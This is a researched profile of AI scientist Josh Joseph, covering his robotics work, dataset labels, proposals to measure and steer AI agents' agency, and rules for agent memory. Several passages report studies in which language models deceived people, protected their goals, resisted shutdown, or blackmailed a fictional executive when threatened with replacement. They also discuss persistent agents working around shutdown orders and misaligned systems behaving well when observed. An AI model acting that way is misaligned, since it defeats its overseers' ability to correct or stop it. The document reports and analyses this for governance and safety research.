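# Josh Joseph on AI Agents and Their Governance

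## Josh Joseph's career and his work on dataset labels

Josh Joseph is a machine learning researcher and the first Chief AI Scientist of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, a research centre at Harvard University. He worked in robotics and then on a project to create labels for the datasets used to train AI systems, which led him to his recent work on AI agents. These are AI systems that use tools or software to take many steps toward a goal with little human direction. He has proposed ways to measure and limit how independently agents act, and rules for what they may remember about their users. In 2026 he began to argue that society must prepare to live with agents that nobody controls. Almost all of this work is joint, and much of the recent work is with Jonathan Zittrain, the Center's faculty director.

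Joseph earned bachelor's degrees in mechanical engineering and applied mathematics from the Rochester Institute of Technology in 2006, then a master's degree (2008) and a doctorate (2014) in aeronautics and astronautics from MIT, according to his Harvard Law School faculty page, *Joshua Joseph*. He then built AI systems for finance and the life sciences. He later returned to MIT as Chief Intelligence Architect of the Quest for Intelligence, an interdisciplinary effort to understand and engineer intelligence, and co-founded Covariance.ai, an MIT startup where he is Chief Science Officer. The Berkman Klein Center announced his present post in July 2025, asking him to lead work on measuring and guiding the agency of AI systems (roughly, how independently and persistently they pursue goals) and to develop benchmarks for qualities other than intelligence. He is also a visiting scientist at MIT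 and a lecturer at Harvard Law School. A colleague told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that he, Zittrain and Joseph gave detailed outside comments on the constitution for Claude, the document with which Anthropic tries to give its models a baseline morality.

### Choosing actions from a wrong model

Joseph's early research dealt with robots in surroundings too complex to describe exactly. To plan ahead, a robot needs a model, which is a rule for predicting what will happen if it takes a given action. Engineers usually choose the general form of the model and let an algorithm fill in the numbers from recorded data, but the form is often wrong. For example, an engineer may use equations for a pole in air to describe a pole in running water, because the water is too hard to describe or because a richer model would need more data than anyone can collect. Researchers call a class of models misspecified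 when no choice of numbers makes it match the world.

The usual procedure is to choose the parameters that best predict the recorded data and then plan as if the resulting model were true. Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues pointed out in *Reinforcement learning with misspecified model classes* (2013) that this can produce bad actions even with unlimited data. When every available model is wrong somewhere, choosing the one that predicts best ignores which errors matter for the task. The chosen model may be accurate about places the robot should never visit but very inaccurate at the one spot where a wrong move ruins the attempt.

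Each setting of a model's parameters has a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that would be best if the model were true. Joseph and colleagues pick the parameters whose policy earns the highest expected reward in the real system, however poorly the model predicts. The usual method instead picks the parameters that make the recorded events most probable. It is impractical to try thousands of policies on a real robot, so the algorithm estimates each policy's reward from old recordings. It starts from the initial state, works out what the policy would do there, finds the recorded step that most resembles that state and action, and moves to the state that followed. It repeats this until it has built a whole episode. Then it adjusts each parameter slightly up and down and keeps the changes that raise the estimated reward.

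One test used a standard simulation in which a car in a valley must reach the top of the right-hand hill. The team put a rock on the slope that slowed the car, and added another valley to the left with different physics. The model class could not represent the rock or the difference in physics. The model that predicted best never got the car to the top, because data from the left valley distorted its estimates for the right one. When the team removed those data by hand, the model fitted for prediction worked again, but a fairly small rock made it fail. The model chosen for reward did as well as a planner with the true physics when the rock was small, and still got the car to the top with much larger rocks.

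In a harder, physical experiment, the researchers attached a thin plate to a motorised cart in a channel of flowing water and tried to keep the plate pointing upstream, a position from which the current pushes it away. They had about 45 minutes of recordings from poor controllers, none of which kept the plate in place for more than a few seconds. Using a textbook model with only three parameters (two masses and a length), the reward-based method produced a controller that balanced the plate for the full ten seconds in all ten trials. Fitting the same model for prediction produced a controller that lasted less than a second on average.

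The method's theoretical guarantees are weaker than that result might suggest. The algorithm is certain to find the best model in its class only with infinitely dense data and unlimited computing; with ordinary data, it is guaranteed to do no worse on average than the usual fit. The method also needs a reward that someone can write down, which is easy for balancing a plate but much harder for running errands on someone's behalf. In his MIT thesis under Nicholas Roy, *Decision making in the presence of complex dynamics from limited, batch data*, Joseph (2014) combined this line of work with a different remedy, letting the model grow more detailed as more data arrive.

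### The 2018 Dataset Nutrition Label

The label project addressed how little people often know about the data they are about to fit a model to. Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018), in *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, proposed a standard summary of a dataset's contents, origin and known problems, patterned on the Nutrition Facts panel that a 1990 US law introduced for food. They objected mainly that developers tended to look for bias too late, after they had built a model and sometimes after it had done harm, when going back to the data was difficult.

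The team ran an anonymous online survey to learn how people worked in practice. Of the respondents, 47% reported doing some form of data analysis before building a model, 74% said their organisations had no explicit best practices for it, and 59% said they relied mainly on experience and on teaching themselves. These figures are not good estimates for the profession as a whole. Holland and colleagues call the survey's reach limited and note that it leaned heavily towards Americans and Europeans in the private sector.

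Their label consists of separate modules, which a publisher can combine as the dataset allows. Only the metadata module is required. The prototype had seven modules, and the team rated each on how much manual work it takes and how much of the underlying data it exposes.

| Module | What it contains | Manual effort | Data exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | File name, format, size, licence, dates, share of missing cells | High | Low |
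| Provenance | Source, contact details, version history | High | Low |
| Variables | A description of each column in words | High | Medium |
| Statistics | Simple statistics for every column | Low | Medium |
| Pair plots | How any two chosen columns vary together | Low | High |
| Probabilistic model | Synthetic data from a statistical model of the dataset | Medium | High |
| Ground truth correlations | Correlations with an outside reference such as the census | Medium | High |

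The ratings show a trade-off for anyone with confidential data. Software can draw pair plots with almost no effort, but the plots reveal a good deal of what is in the dataset. Someone has to write the safest modules by hand.

For the prototype, the newsroom ProPublica gave the team access to Dollars for Docs, its database of payments from drug and device companies to doctors and teaching hospitals between August 2013 and December 2015. In a 500-row sample, the statistics module showed at a glance that the blood thinner Xarelto was the most frequent product and Aciphex the least frequent. The pair plots linked high payments to California and New York, a pattern that should mainly prompt an analyst to correct for population. For drugs with few entries, the probabilistic module used BayesDB, a program from MIT, to infer how likely payments were in each state.

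The ground truth module compared payments in the database with 2010 US census figures by zip code. For both total payments and spending per person, it computed Pearson's correlation coefficient, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line on a scale from −1 to +1. Total payments had a slight positive correlation with white zip codes and a slight negative one with rural zip codes. Spending per person showed similar overall trends.

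If an analyst used these data to predict where companies will spend money on doctors, the model might pick up race through the seemingly harmless zip code, even without a column for race. The module's warning about this is modest because the correlations are slight, describe places rather than the doctors who took the money or their patients, and don't establish a cause. Holland and colleagues intend the module as initial evidence that a closer look is worthwhile, which seems about right.

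However, the module's usefulness depends on the reference data. If the census had missed many Hispanic residents in cities where companies paid doctors unusually well, the module would understate the link between payments and Hispanic population, and the analyst might take the low number as a reason to stop looking. An error in the other direction could lead someone to correct a pattern that does not exist. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that bad reference data can make the comparison futile or even harmful, and they suggest labelling the reference datasets too, but this helps only if somebody already knows about the flaw. Even with a perfect census, the module would catch only the proxies that someone thought to test, and the team expected others to turn up as models became more complex.

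### A label that depends on the use

*The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 redesign of the label that followed feedback from data scientists, analysts, product managers and dataset owners. These users said that one static label could not be relevant to everybody, because the same data can serve countless purposes. They usually had a particular use in mind and wanted to know what might go wrong with it, but many lacked the time or expertise to work that out from general information. For example, having few dark-skinned patients in a collection of skin photographs would be a serious problem for a cancer-screening tool but would hardly matter for software that compresses image files.

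The new label starts with the user's purpose. A user first selects a use case and then a "prediction", the team's term for the mathematical method or strategy that will address it. The label then lists alerts specific to those choices, coloured to show whether there is a known way to mitigate each problem. Green alerts are for information and need no action. The label also includes an overview and a longer set of questions and answers about the dataset's composition, origin and upkeep. The team took many of those questions from Datasheets for Datasets, a rival proposal by Timnit Gebru and others. The first datasets planned for the new format were state-level COVID-19 figures, records of evictions and housing complaints in New York City, and two sets of melanoma images.

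The redesign also dropped the quantitative modules. Chmielinski and colleagues explain that feedback had pushed them towards context and qualitative information, and that they expected to bring measurements back later. This was a loss, because an alert appears only if a person has thought of both the problem and the use, whereas the census comparison could reveal a relationship that nobody had suspected. The team concedes that the label may miss harms from uses it does not list. A third generation followed in 2022, and The Data Nutrition Project, the nonprofit that grew out of the work, describes it chiefly in terms of intended uses, data cleaning, reviews, subpopulations and known risks. The case for the labels depends on their readers going on to build better models, but neither the 2018 paper nor its successor tests whether they do.

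How much of this was Joseph's doing is hard to say. He is the fourth of five authors on the 2018 paper, which credits Holland, Hosny and Chmielinski as equal contributors, and the fourth of seven on the second. The project's website later listed him among its former collaborators, under "AI Research". The work did give him an early tie to his present employer, since the project began in Assembly, a fellowship that the Berkman Klein Center ran with the MIT Media Lab. (The Center dates his participation to 2021, but the second paper, a text from 2020, already calls him a former fellow.)

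Dataset documentation has since become common, though mostly in other formats. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) count the Nutrition Label among several earlier schemes that largely produce prose, which takes a lot of work to write and is hard to reuse at scale. The current standard is Croissant, a machine-readable format. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, three large data-sharing sites, support it, and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, made it compulsory for dataset submissions in 2026. Across 602 papers that introduced datasets, Arda and colleagues found information for 64% of Croissant's 30 fields on average. Nearly every paper names and describes its dataset. Of the 102 papers that human annotators checked, 74% discuss known biases and 43% give the demographics of the people who labelled the data. For the other 500 papers, which only software had read,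 the figures are 49% and 30%.

Those papers mostly concern heavily downloaded datasets, so they probably make documentation across the field look better than it is. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that only 12.9% of the 554,300 datasets in Hugging Face's wider catalogue carry a tag for the task they serve. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first released in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked the web pages of 100 popular datasets for items including pair plots, a probabilistic model and ground truth correlations, which are among the label's more ambitious modules. None of the pages had any of the three. They also noticed that publishers tended to supply information when a site's own form had a place for it and omit it otherwise, which suggests that the conference's rule may improve documentation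 more than any particular label design.

### From datasets to agents

Such documentation informs a decision that someone makes before building a system. Joseph's later work is about the decisions an agent itself makes after it is built. In the spring of 2025 he taught a course called Agentic AI and the Law with Zittrain and Jordi Weinstock, a senior adviser at the Center. On the first day they had Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, order cookies for the class. In a text for the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Joseph recalls that it went "okay" and that he had to intervene a few times, especially when the agent tried to have the cookies delivered to Portugal.

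Like most current agents, Operator runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from text to produce language and code. A chatbot built on the same kind of model might recommend a bakery and leave the person to place the order. The agent has to find the shop, fill the basket, enter an address and pay, and a mistake at any step can cost money. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) recounts another case, in which a shopping bot bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 with taxes and fees.

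Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers or users did not intend. The Portuguese address fits a broad reading of that definition, but it looks like an ordinary mistake, and there is no sign that the agent had any goal other than getting the cookies. Systems that pursue the wrong goal competently are a greater worry. Loss of control is a separate problem, in which people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system. The class was not close to that, since Joseph was watching and could step in. His concern is with AI systems collectively. He told Farrar (2026), in *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, that they "may not generally remain in our (collective) control". This is a prediction, and the botched delivery is not evidence for or against it.

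By January 2026 he thought agents had passed the stage of the "interesting demo". He had spent much of the holidays using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for work and side projects, including one that put Claude into a small robot. He found that he had to fix the code or redirect the model far less than a few months earlier. He now believed such tools were better than most junior engineers and researchers he had worked with, both at writing and shipping code and at designing and running experiments. He added that they still needed significant oversight and guidance, but so did junior staff. This is one experienced person's impression, and he offers no measurements for it, but he was comparing the tools with people whose work he knew and describing a change he had seen in his own habits.

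The judgement left him worried about where, when and how people should adopt these systems. For organisations, he rejects two extremes: carrying on as though LLMs did not exist, and never hiring another junior engineer or researcher. He does not say which course between them is right. Ending junior hiring has an obvious difficulty, since somebody must supervise the agents and senior engineers start as junior ones. He is gloomier about individuals. He struggles to see how people in most white-collar jobs could keep up with colleagues who use the tools heavily, although he hopes this is only a failure of his imagination.

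Joseph caught the wrong address in the cookie order because he expected trouble and was paying attention. As agents need fewer corrections, people have less reason to watch them, and the remaining errors become easier to miss. Joseph stresses the widening gap in capability between these systems and their users, and wants developers to build systems that empower users and serve their interests. He said the Center's projects for 2026 include one on detecting whether a model is loyal to its user or to its provider, and another on measuring and finely controlling the agency of LLM-based agents.

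## Measuring and limiting the agency of AI agents

The agency project takes up an idea from *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025), a short paper from the previous year. It proposed measuring an agent's level of agency from the activity inside its model, and adjusting that level while the agent works. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), where Seán Boddy is a research coordinator, announced the paper that September. In tests, LLMs have deceived people, protected their goals from change and resisted being shut down. Boddy and Joseph regard such behaviour as an ordinary consequence of current training and expect the harm to grow as models improve. They attribute the behaviour to agency, which they say nobody has the tools to measure or control.

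Zittrain had already described agents in similar terms in a 2024 Lawfare podcast quoted by the Berkman Klein Center. He thought of them "as dials", with a system becoming more agentic as the dials turn from 0 towards 11. Boddy and Joseph try to identify the dials and explain how engineers could build them. They report no experiment and say the approach still needs empirical validation across domains and types of agent.

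### Three dimensions of agency

Most tests of agents measure how many tasks an agent completes, how well it reasons or whether it picks the right tool. Boddy and Joseph object that such scores mix intelligence with agency. Suppose two agents each finish 70% of their office tasks, but one checks with its user before every decision and the other never does. They get the same score, although most employers would want to know about the difference. A low score is just as ambiguous, since the agent may have lacked the skill or given up early. Even Vending-Bench, which tests whether agents behave coherently over long periods, does not measure agency separately.

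Boddy and Joseph looked for features of agency that recur in biology, philosophy, psychology, law and computer science, and settled on three. A travel-booking agent can illustrate all three.

- **Preference rigidity** is how consistently a system keeps its preferences and habits of decision from task to task. A rigid agent goes on booking direct flights even when the user has asked for the cheapest route.
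- **Independent operation** is how far a system proceeds without human oversight, filling gaps with reasonable assumptions. Told to find a hotel near a conference, a very independent agent takes the dates from the user's calendar, guesses a budget and pays. A less independent one asks.
- **Goal persistence** is how steadily a system pursues a goal when it meets obstacles, changing its approach as needed. If the hotel's website rejects the card, a persistent agent tries another site and then emails the hotel, while a less persistent one reports the problem and stops.

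### How an agency slider would work

An LLM processes text in a stack of layers, each of which produces thousands of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that some abstract properties, such as honesty, correspond to directions among these numbers. Steering adds a little of the right direction to the activations, which can make the property stronger or weaker in the model's output without retraining.

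Boddy and Joseph would train two probes for each dimension of agency, using scenarios that run over many steps. A probe is a simple formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The reader probe gives a score for, say, independent operation. The control probe supplies the direction in which to push. The user sets a target between −1 and 1, and a controller adjusts the strength of the push until the reader's score meets the target, much as a thermostat runs the heating until the room reaches the chosen temperature. The push itself is

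h_ℓ ← h_ℓ + α_d v_{d,ℓ}

Here ℓ is the layer number, h_ℓ is the activations at that layer, and d is the dimension. The control probe's direction for that dimension at that layer is v_{d,ℓ}, and α_d is the strength of the push, which is negative to reduce agency. The arrow means the sum replaces the old activations. Engineers would choose the layers where the push changes behaviour most on tasks kept out of the training.

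In an example with invented numbers, a layer has only two activations, h = (3, 1), and a reader computes a score as 0.5 times the first, minus 0.6 times the second, minus 0.3. The score is 0.6, which indicates a fairly independent agent, and the user wants −0.2. The control direction is v = (0.4, −0.2). With α = −1, the activations become (2.6, 1.2) and the score drops to 0.28, still too high. With α = −2.5, they become (2, 1.5), the score is −0.2, and the controller holds that setting. One could calculate α in advance here, but in a real model the activations change with every word and later layers transform the adjustment, so a fixed α would soon miss the target.

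The paper leaves some engineering details unresolved, including how the reader's raw score maps onto the scale from −1 to 1. It does define the unit for α, so that a value of 1 should move the raw score by one standard deviation on a standard set of calibration tasks. Boddy and Joseph expect this to give a slider setting the same meaning across models and deployments, which is a strong claim.

They see two advantages over giving the agent instructions or watching what it does. A slider allows fine adjustment, and a deceptive agent should find it harder to disguise its activations than its words. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also supports looking inside the agent. It argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems improve, because a system with the wrong goals may behave well when that serves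 them. This is a reason to want a reliable way to read a system's internals, but it doesn't show that a probe for agency would be reliable.

### The chatbot dashboard behind the idea

The method comes from a study of what chatbots assume about their users, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). They generated thousands of artificial conversations with users of known age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, then trained probes to predict those attributes from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. The best reading probes were right on 94% to 98% of conversations not used in training.

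To test control, the team asked the model 30 questions per attribute while pushing its activations towards contrasting kinds of user. GPT-4 then judged which answer went with which user. It was right in 93% to 100% of cases when the team steered with separately trained control probes, and in 80% to 93% when the team steered with the reading probes. The probes that read best were not the ones that steered best, which is a good reason for Boddy and Joseph to use separate probes for reading and steering. One odd effect was that the chatbot, which had earlier offered direct flights to Hawaii, said there were none when the team set the user's status to low.

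Chen and colleagues also put the readings on a dashboard with controls and had 19 people try it, most of them students or researchers. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard showed the correct age, gender and education for a user 78% of the time on average, well below the accuracy on artificial conversations. Over whole conversations, accuracy was lower for women than for men.

Extending this to agency is a considerable step. Anyone can check a probe for a user's age against the correct answer, but somebody has to decide what counts as a highly persistent agent before training a probe to find one. The dashboard study also examined single chatbot replies, whereas agency becomes apparent over many actions.

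### Four uses for regulators

Boddy and Joseph want regulators to require tests of high-risk agents before release, similar to crash tests for cars. A developer would have to show that its agent stays controllable and within its assigned level of agency under adversarial conditions. Agency scores must be comparable across companies for this to work. Testers also need access to the model's activations, which outsiders cannot see through an ordinary chat window.

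They also propose limits by domain, so that even a very capable system would run at low agency in a sensitive setting. A common framework, such as the risk categories of the EU AI Act, would keep the limits consistent. Setting these limits requires more than comparable scores. A limit of 0.3 is arbitrary until someone has shown what goes wrong at 0.4 in that setting, and the slider has to keep the agent below the limit during real work as well as in the test.

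Insurers would charge more for high-agency systems in sensitive domains unless the operator added safeguards. Boddy and Joseph recall that car insurers once pushed for airbags in a similar way. Insurers can use a less precise measure of agency, because a noisy score is enough to set premiums if it predicts losses on average. But they would need records that connect scores with actual claims, which take time to build up.

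The most ambitious use is a hard limit on agency, beyond which developers would have to stop development or deployment. The paper compares it to emission standards, limits on nuclear material and proposed caps on computing power. Inspectors can count chips, but an agency score depends on a trained probe and the scenarios used to train it. Regulators would also need a rule for combining three scores into one limit, and small errors near that limit would matter a great deal. The limit would do nothing about agents that no one can access and modify.

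### The alternative of building no agent

The paper presents sliders as a step towards reducing the risks that motivated a more radical proposal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Such a system would not carry out tasks like booking a hotel, but it could help researchers, or check another agent's proposed action and block it if the probability of harm were too high.

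Bengio and colleagues divide agency into the actions a system can take, its drive towards goals, and its intelligence. They think the dangers of losing control require all three, so their design removes the drive and restricts the actions. Boddy and Joseph treat intelligence as separate from agency and hope to keep some of the benefits of agents by holding agency at a chosen level. Their approach is more practical for a company that already sells agents. Bengio and colleagues expect that others may build agents despite the risks, and they acknowledge that the methods for their own design have so far worked only on short theories in narrow fields.

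The disagreement is over whether engineers can suppress a tendency that a model acquired in training. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors*, a post from the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, says they cannot do this reliably and should instead build systems that never acquire the tendency. Its evidence includes tests in which models threatened with shutdown blackmailed a fictional executive. LawZero grants that such tests had contrived elements, and reports that a Claude model stopped blackmailing when told to put ethical principles first. These results illustrate the worry, but LawZero cites no attempt to suppress the behaviour by steering.

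### Whether agency separates from capability

There is some evidence that it does. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully models use the abilities they have. They tested each model on small jobs, such as measuring a block or building a specified tower, and calculated how well it would do on a larger job if it used those skills fully. Goal-directedness is then

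(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its skills − random result)

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 16 on a task where random moves would score 10 and full use of its abilities would score 18, so it gets (16 − 10) ÷ (18 − 10), or 0.75. Even a weak model gets 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

A model could be skilled at a task without being equally goal-directed. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers to order but did no better than other models when building a tower was one step in a longer task. Models also measured each block fewer times when measuring was only part of the task. Their ranking stayed roughly the same across four tasks, and telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in one simple world of blocks in the spring of 2025, and they left out reasoning models because these often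 made up the world's responses. The results support the general idea of separating agency from skill, but the study did not test the three dimensions or any probe.

Boddy and Joseph's definitions make it harder to separate agency from intelligence. Independent operation involves making *reasonable* assumptions, and goal persistence involves adapting strategies. A more intelligent system will do both better, so a probe trained on successful examples could end up detecting competence instead of agency. To avoid this, its training scenarios would have to include incompetent agents that never ask for help and competent ones that often do.

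Three dimensions are also probably not enough, and Boddy and Joseph do not claim that they are. The most obvious omission is which systems the agent can access. An agent that controls a power grid is much more dangerous than one with the same three scores that can only read a calendar. Setting limits by domain would address part of this problem, but a single ceiling for all agents would not.

### The closest test so far

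The three dimensions may also not all be separate inside a model. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) tried to steer five traits, including autonomy and persistence, in an open model from the Qwen family. The model worked through 50 scenarios in which it could run code, search the web, handle files or ask the user for help.

Steering for autonomy worked at a medium strength, cutting requests for help from about one per scenario to one in every eight scenarios and raising other tool calls from 0.3 to 2.1 per scenario. The effect held at the next strength up, but at the two highest strengths the model stopped using tools. Steering for persistence failed at every strength. At the medium setting, the direction meant to increase persistence made the agent take fewer turns. The direction meant to increase deference made it ask the user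 less often, so an operator using it to make the agent more deferential would have had the opposite effect.

Yap concludes that all five directions act mainly on one "agency axis", running from asking to acting. That conclusion may be too strong, because the study counts an agent as autonomous if it never asks the user, so an agent that does nothing gets the highest score. Steering for persistence mostly stopped the questions without adding other actions, so some of the shared axis could simply reflect the model doing less.

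Two other results bear on the slider's design. Probes for risk-taking and for eagerness to use tools predicted their traits almost equally well, but only steering with the second changed the agent's behaviour, so a probe can accurately measure something that doesn't influence behaviour. Steering also had no effect when Yap applied it only while the model was writing, apparently because processing the prompt had already determined whether the model would ask or act. A controller that intervened halfway through an answer might therefore be too late, though it could still act before the next step. Yap tested only one model and only increased each trait, whereas a regulator would usually want to reduce agency.

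### Persistence and the off switch

For critical infrastructure, Boddy and Joseph suggest low preference rigidity, low independence and, for reliability, high goal persistence. An agent that cools a plant, for example, should not give up at the first error message. But Boddy and Joseph define persistence as pursuing a goal despite obstacles, and an operator who tries to switch the agent off is also an obstacle. Bengio and colleagues argue that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so a system that pursues its goal hard enough has a reason to resist shutdown.

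Low independence might offset this if it makes the agent check with people before trying a new approach. That depends on the sliders moving separately, and Yap's results give little reason to expect that they would. A better remedy would be to redefine persistence so that it includes working around broken sensors and failed connections, but never around an authorised order to stop. The training scenarios would then have to reward an agent for working around such faults and for obeying such orders. Until someone has tested a slider defined this way, low persistence and a backup system look like the safer choice for a power station.

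### How reliably steering changes behaviour

Some studies do find the smooth control that Boddy and Joseph hope for. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that stronger steering steadily increased a personality trait, excluding settings that badly damaged the model's fluency. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), steering gradually shifted the point at which simulated people chose a risky lottery, while prompts tended to have all-or-nothing effects. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions for emotions inside a large commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and steering the model along them changed its behaviour.

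Results on harder tasks are less encouraging. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with written instructions on three small open models. In one task, which comes close to independent operation, the model has to decide whether to use a tool, ask for missing information or decline. In another, it has to use tools correctly throughout a whole conversation. The table gives success rates for the unsteered model, written instructions and steering with a linear probe, the kind that Boddy and Joseph propose.

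| Task | Model | Unsteered | Instructions | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act, ask or decline | Qwen3-8B | 32.0% | 40.5% | 41.0% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 25.7% | 41.0% | 25.8% |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 38.7% | 65.7% | 39.5% |
| Whole conversation | Qwen3-8B | 8.3% | 9.5% | 9.8% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.0% |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

On the decision task, the probe matched instructions on one model and had almost no effect on the other two. It did slightly better than instructions in two of the three conversation tests, but succeeded too rarely to be reliable. For simple rules of style, such as writing in lower case, instructions succeeded about 90% to 96% of the time on average, depending on the model, while the best steering method succeeded less than 40% of the time. The models were small, and none of the methods used a feedback controller like the slider's. Still,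 Cai and colleagues show that an operator who wants an agent to ask more questions should first try telling it to.

Agency may be especially hard to steer. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that traits such as being autonomous and goal-oriented leave limited room for steering in open models, probably because developers already train for them. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) also describes steering only when necessary, without harming a model's other abilities, as challenging and little explored.

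The weakest claim seems to be that a setting would mean the same thing everywhere. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) measured how strong a push had to be to reach half its full effect, first in ordinary chat and then in an agent that uses tools. As an agent, Gemma-3-12B needed only 62% of the strength it needed in chat, while Llama-3.1-8B needed about a fifth more. Boddy and Joseph's controller could correct for such shifts by finding the right strength each time, but only if the reader's score means the same thing in agent work as in chat, which Pinto did not test.

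The most useful next experiment would be to reduce a capable agent's independence or persistence, then test whether it asks and stops when it should while still doing its job. The project Joseph described to the Berkman Klein Center in January 2026 is the natural place for this experiment, but the project had published no results by early December.

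## Rules for AI that serves a user: memory, roles and loyalty

An agent can learn a lot about its user, even if it asks before every purchase. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, consider who should control that information. Kevin Frazier runs a programme on AI and innovation at the University of Texas law school. The two define memory as an AI system's ability to retain information from past interactions and use it in later ones. A single memory is typically a short conclusion about the user, such as a preference for aisle seats. The agent stores it in ordinary language and rereads it when a new request comes in. Many memories are therefore the agent's guesses about users, who never typed them and may never have seen them.

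Frazier and Joseph compare the agent to an executive assistant who has worked for you for years and knows your favourite seat, your social security number and when you need coffee, although you never asked them to learn any of it. In their example, you get a better job and cannot take the assistant with you. A written handover seems good enough until the assistant reminds you to listen to a podcast your boss mentioned, and you realise you would pay a lot to keep them. An agent that had read all your emails and card statements for years would be even harder to give up.

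An agent could store everything it sees. It might then detect that you go to the pub after days with more than three hours of meetings, and start reserving a table whenever your calendar is full, even though you are trying to drink less. Or it could ask after each request what to keep, for how long and for what purpose. Most people would tire of this and either stop using the agent or agree to everything, as they do with website cookies. Choosing what to forget is also risky. Someone who told the agent to forget their peanut allergy, and doesn't remember doing so, might ask it to order lunch and end up in hospital.

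A colleague or spouse might add an entry to your profile without your knowledge, or the agent might infer something false about you from your conversations with other people. To correct such entries, you would have to take on the new chore of regularly reading your own profile.

### Moving memories to another company

Frazier and Joseph discuss three kinds of control over stored memories: taking them elsewhere, correcting them and deciding how long they last. Letting users correct memories carries risks, since a false weight could affect medical advice and a false salary could affect a tax filing. But some people have good reasons to edit their profile, such as avoiding discrimination. Old memories are useful, but the longer a company keeps them, the greater the chance of a leak, a subpoena or misuse. Users also cannot easily check whether a company has removed a deleted memory from its backups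 and training data.

Portability matters most for competition. If changing agents means starting from nothing, people will stay with a worse one. A company might refuse to release memories by claiming that its system's conclusions about a user are its own property, or that moving them is insecure. It could also bundle its agent with products people already use, as Microsoft did with Teams and Office 365, and make their email or calendar work only with that agent. Frazier and Joseph ask whether regulators should require agent-free versions of such products, or let customers substitute a rival agent.

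They recall that people once had to give up their phone number to change carriers, until regulators made numbers portable. But a phone number means the same thing to every carrier, whereas one agent's note that you like emails to get to the point might be read by another as meaning that you ignore niceties. A mandatory format for memories would reduce such misunderstandings, but imposing it too early could keep the technology from developing.

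Frazier and Joseph's alternative is to make companies let the old agent brief the new one. It could write a handover document or answer thousands of the new agent's questions, and companies could compete on how well their agents learn from rivals' agents. The two see several problems. The old agent might pass on an employer's secrets along with your preferences, and it is unclear who would be liable if the briefing was wrong. A company could also deliberately train its agents to be "bad teachers". This last problem looks the hardest to police, because a poor briefing may be unintentional. A regulator could at least compare how well an agent briefs its own maker's next model with how well it briefs a competitor's.

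The article consists mostly of questions. Its one firm recommendation is that policymakers act quickly, before a few companies' policies become the norm. This conflicts somewhat with its warning about premature standards, though a requirement to allow briefings would be easier to revise than a fixed format.

The main companies now offer a basic version of the handover. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt for the user to paste into the old assistant. The prompt asks for a list of everything the assistant has stored, word for word where possible, and for confirmation that the list is complete. The user then pastes the answer into Claude. To leave Claude, the user asks it to write out its memories in the same way. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes a similar procedure, and Gemini also accepts whole chat histories from ChatGPT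 and Claude. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* shows that the method also works for leaving ChatGPT, although ChatGPT produces a summary.

These tools make switching easier, but the user has to rely on the old assistant's statement that nothing is missing. Anthropic calls imports experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work, which could include a peanut allergy. Google limits its tool to adults with personal accounts and does not offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

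The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers part of this by letting people obtain data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable form. That clearly includes what a user typed, but it is less clear whether it includes what an agent inferred, and the regulation does not require a rival company to import any of the data. In *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend* (2025), an essay mainly about the harm that chatbots do to young people, J. B. Branch asks the US Congress to give users of AI products a right to access, correct, delete and export their data.

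### Choosing a role at the start

Zittrain and Joseph replied to that essay in early 2026, in *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, a collection of letters in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. They trace the harms to chatbots never declaring what role they play for their users. A chatbot that starts by explaining calculus to a teenager may become a friend, a companion or even a therapist without anything marking the change. By contrast, the owner of a Swiss Army knife has to choose a tool each time, and a bank cannot quietly turn a savings account into an account for trading with borrowed money. California already required chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but users can't tell from that which role the AI is playing.

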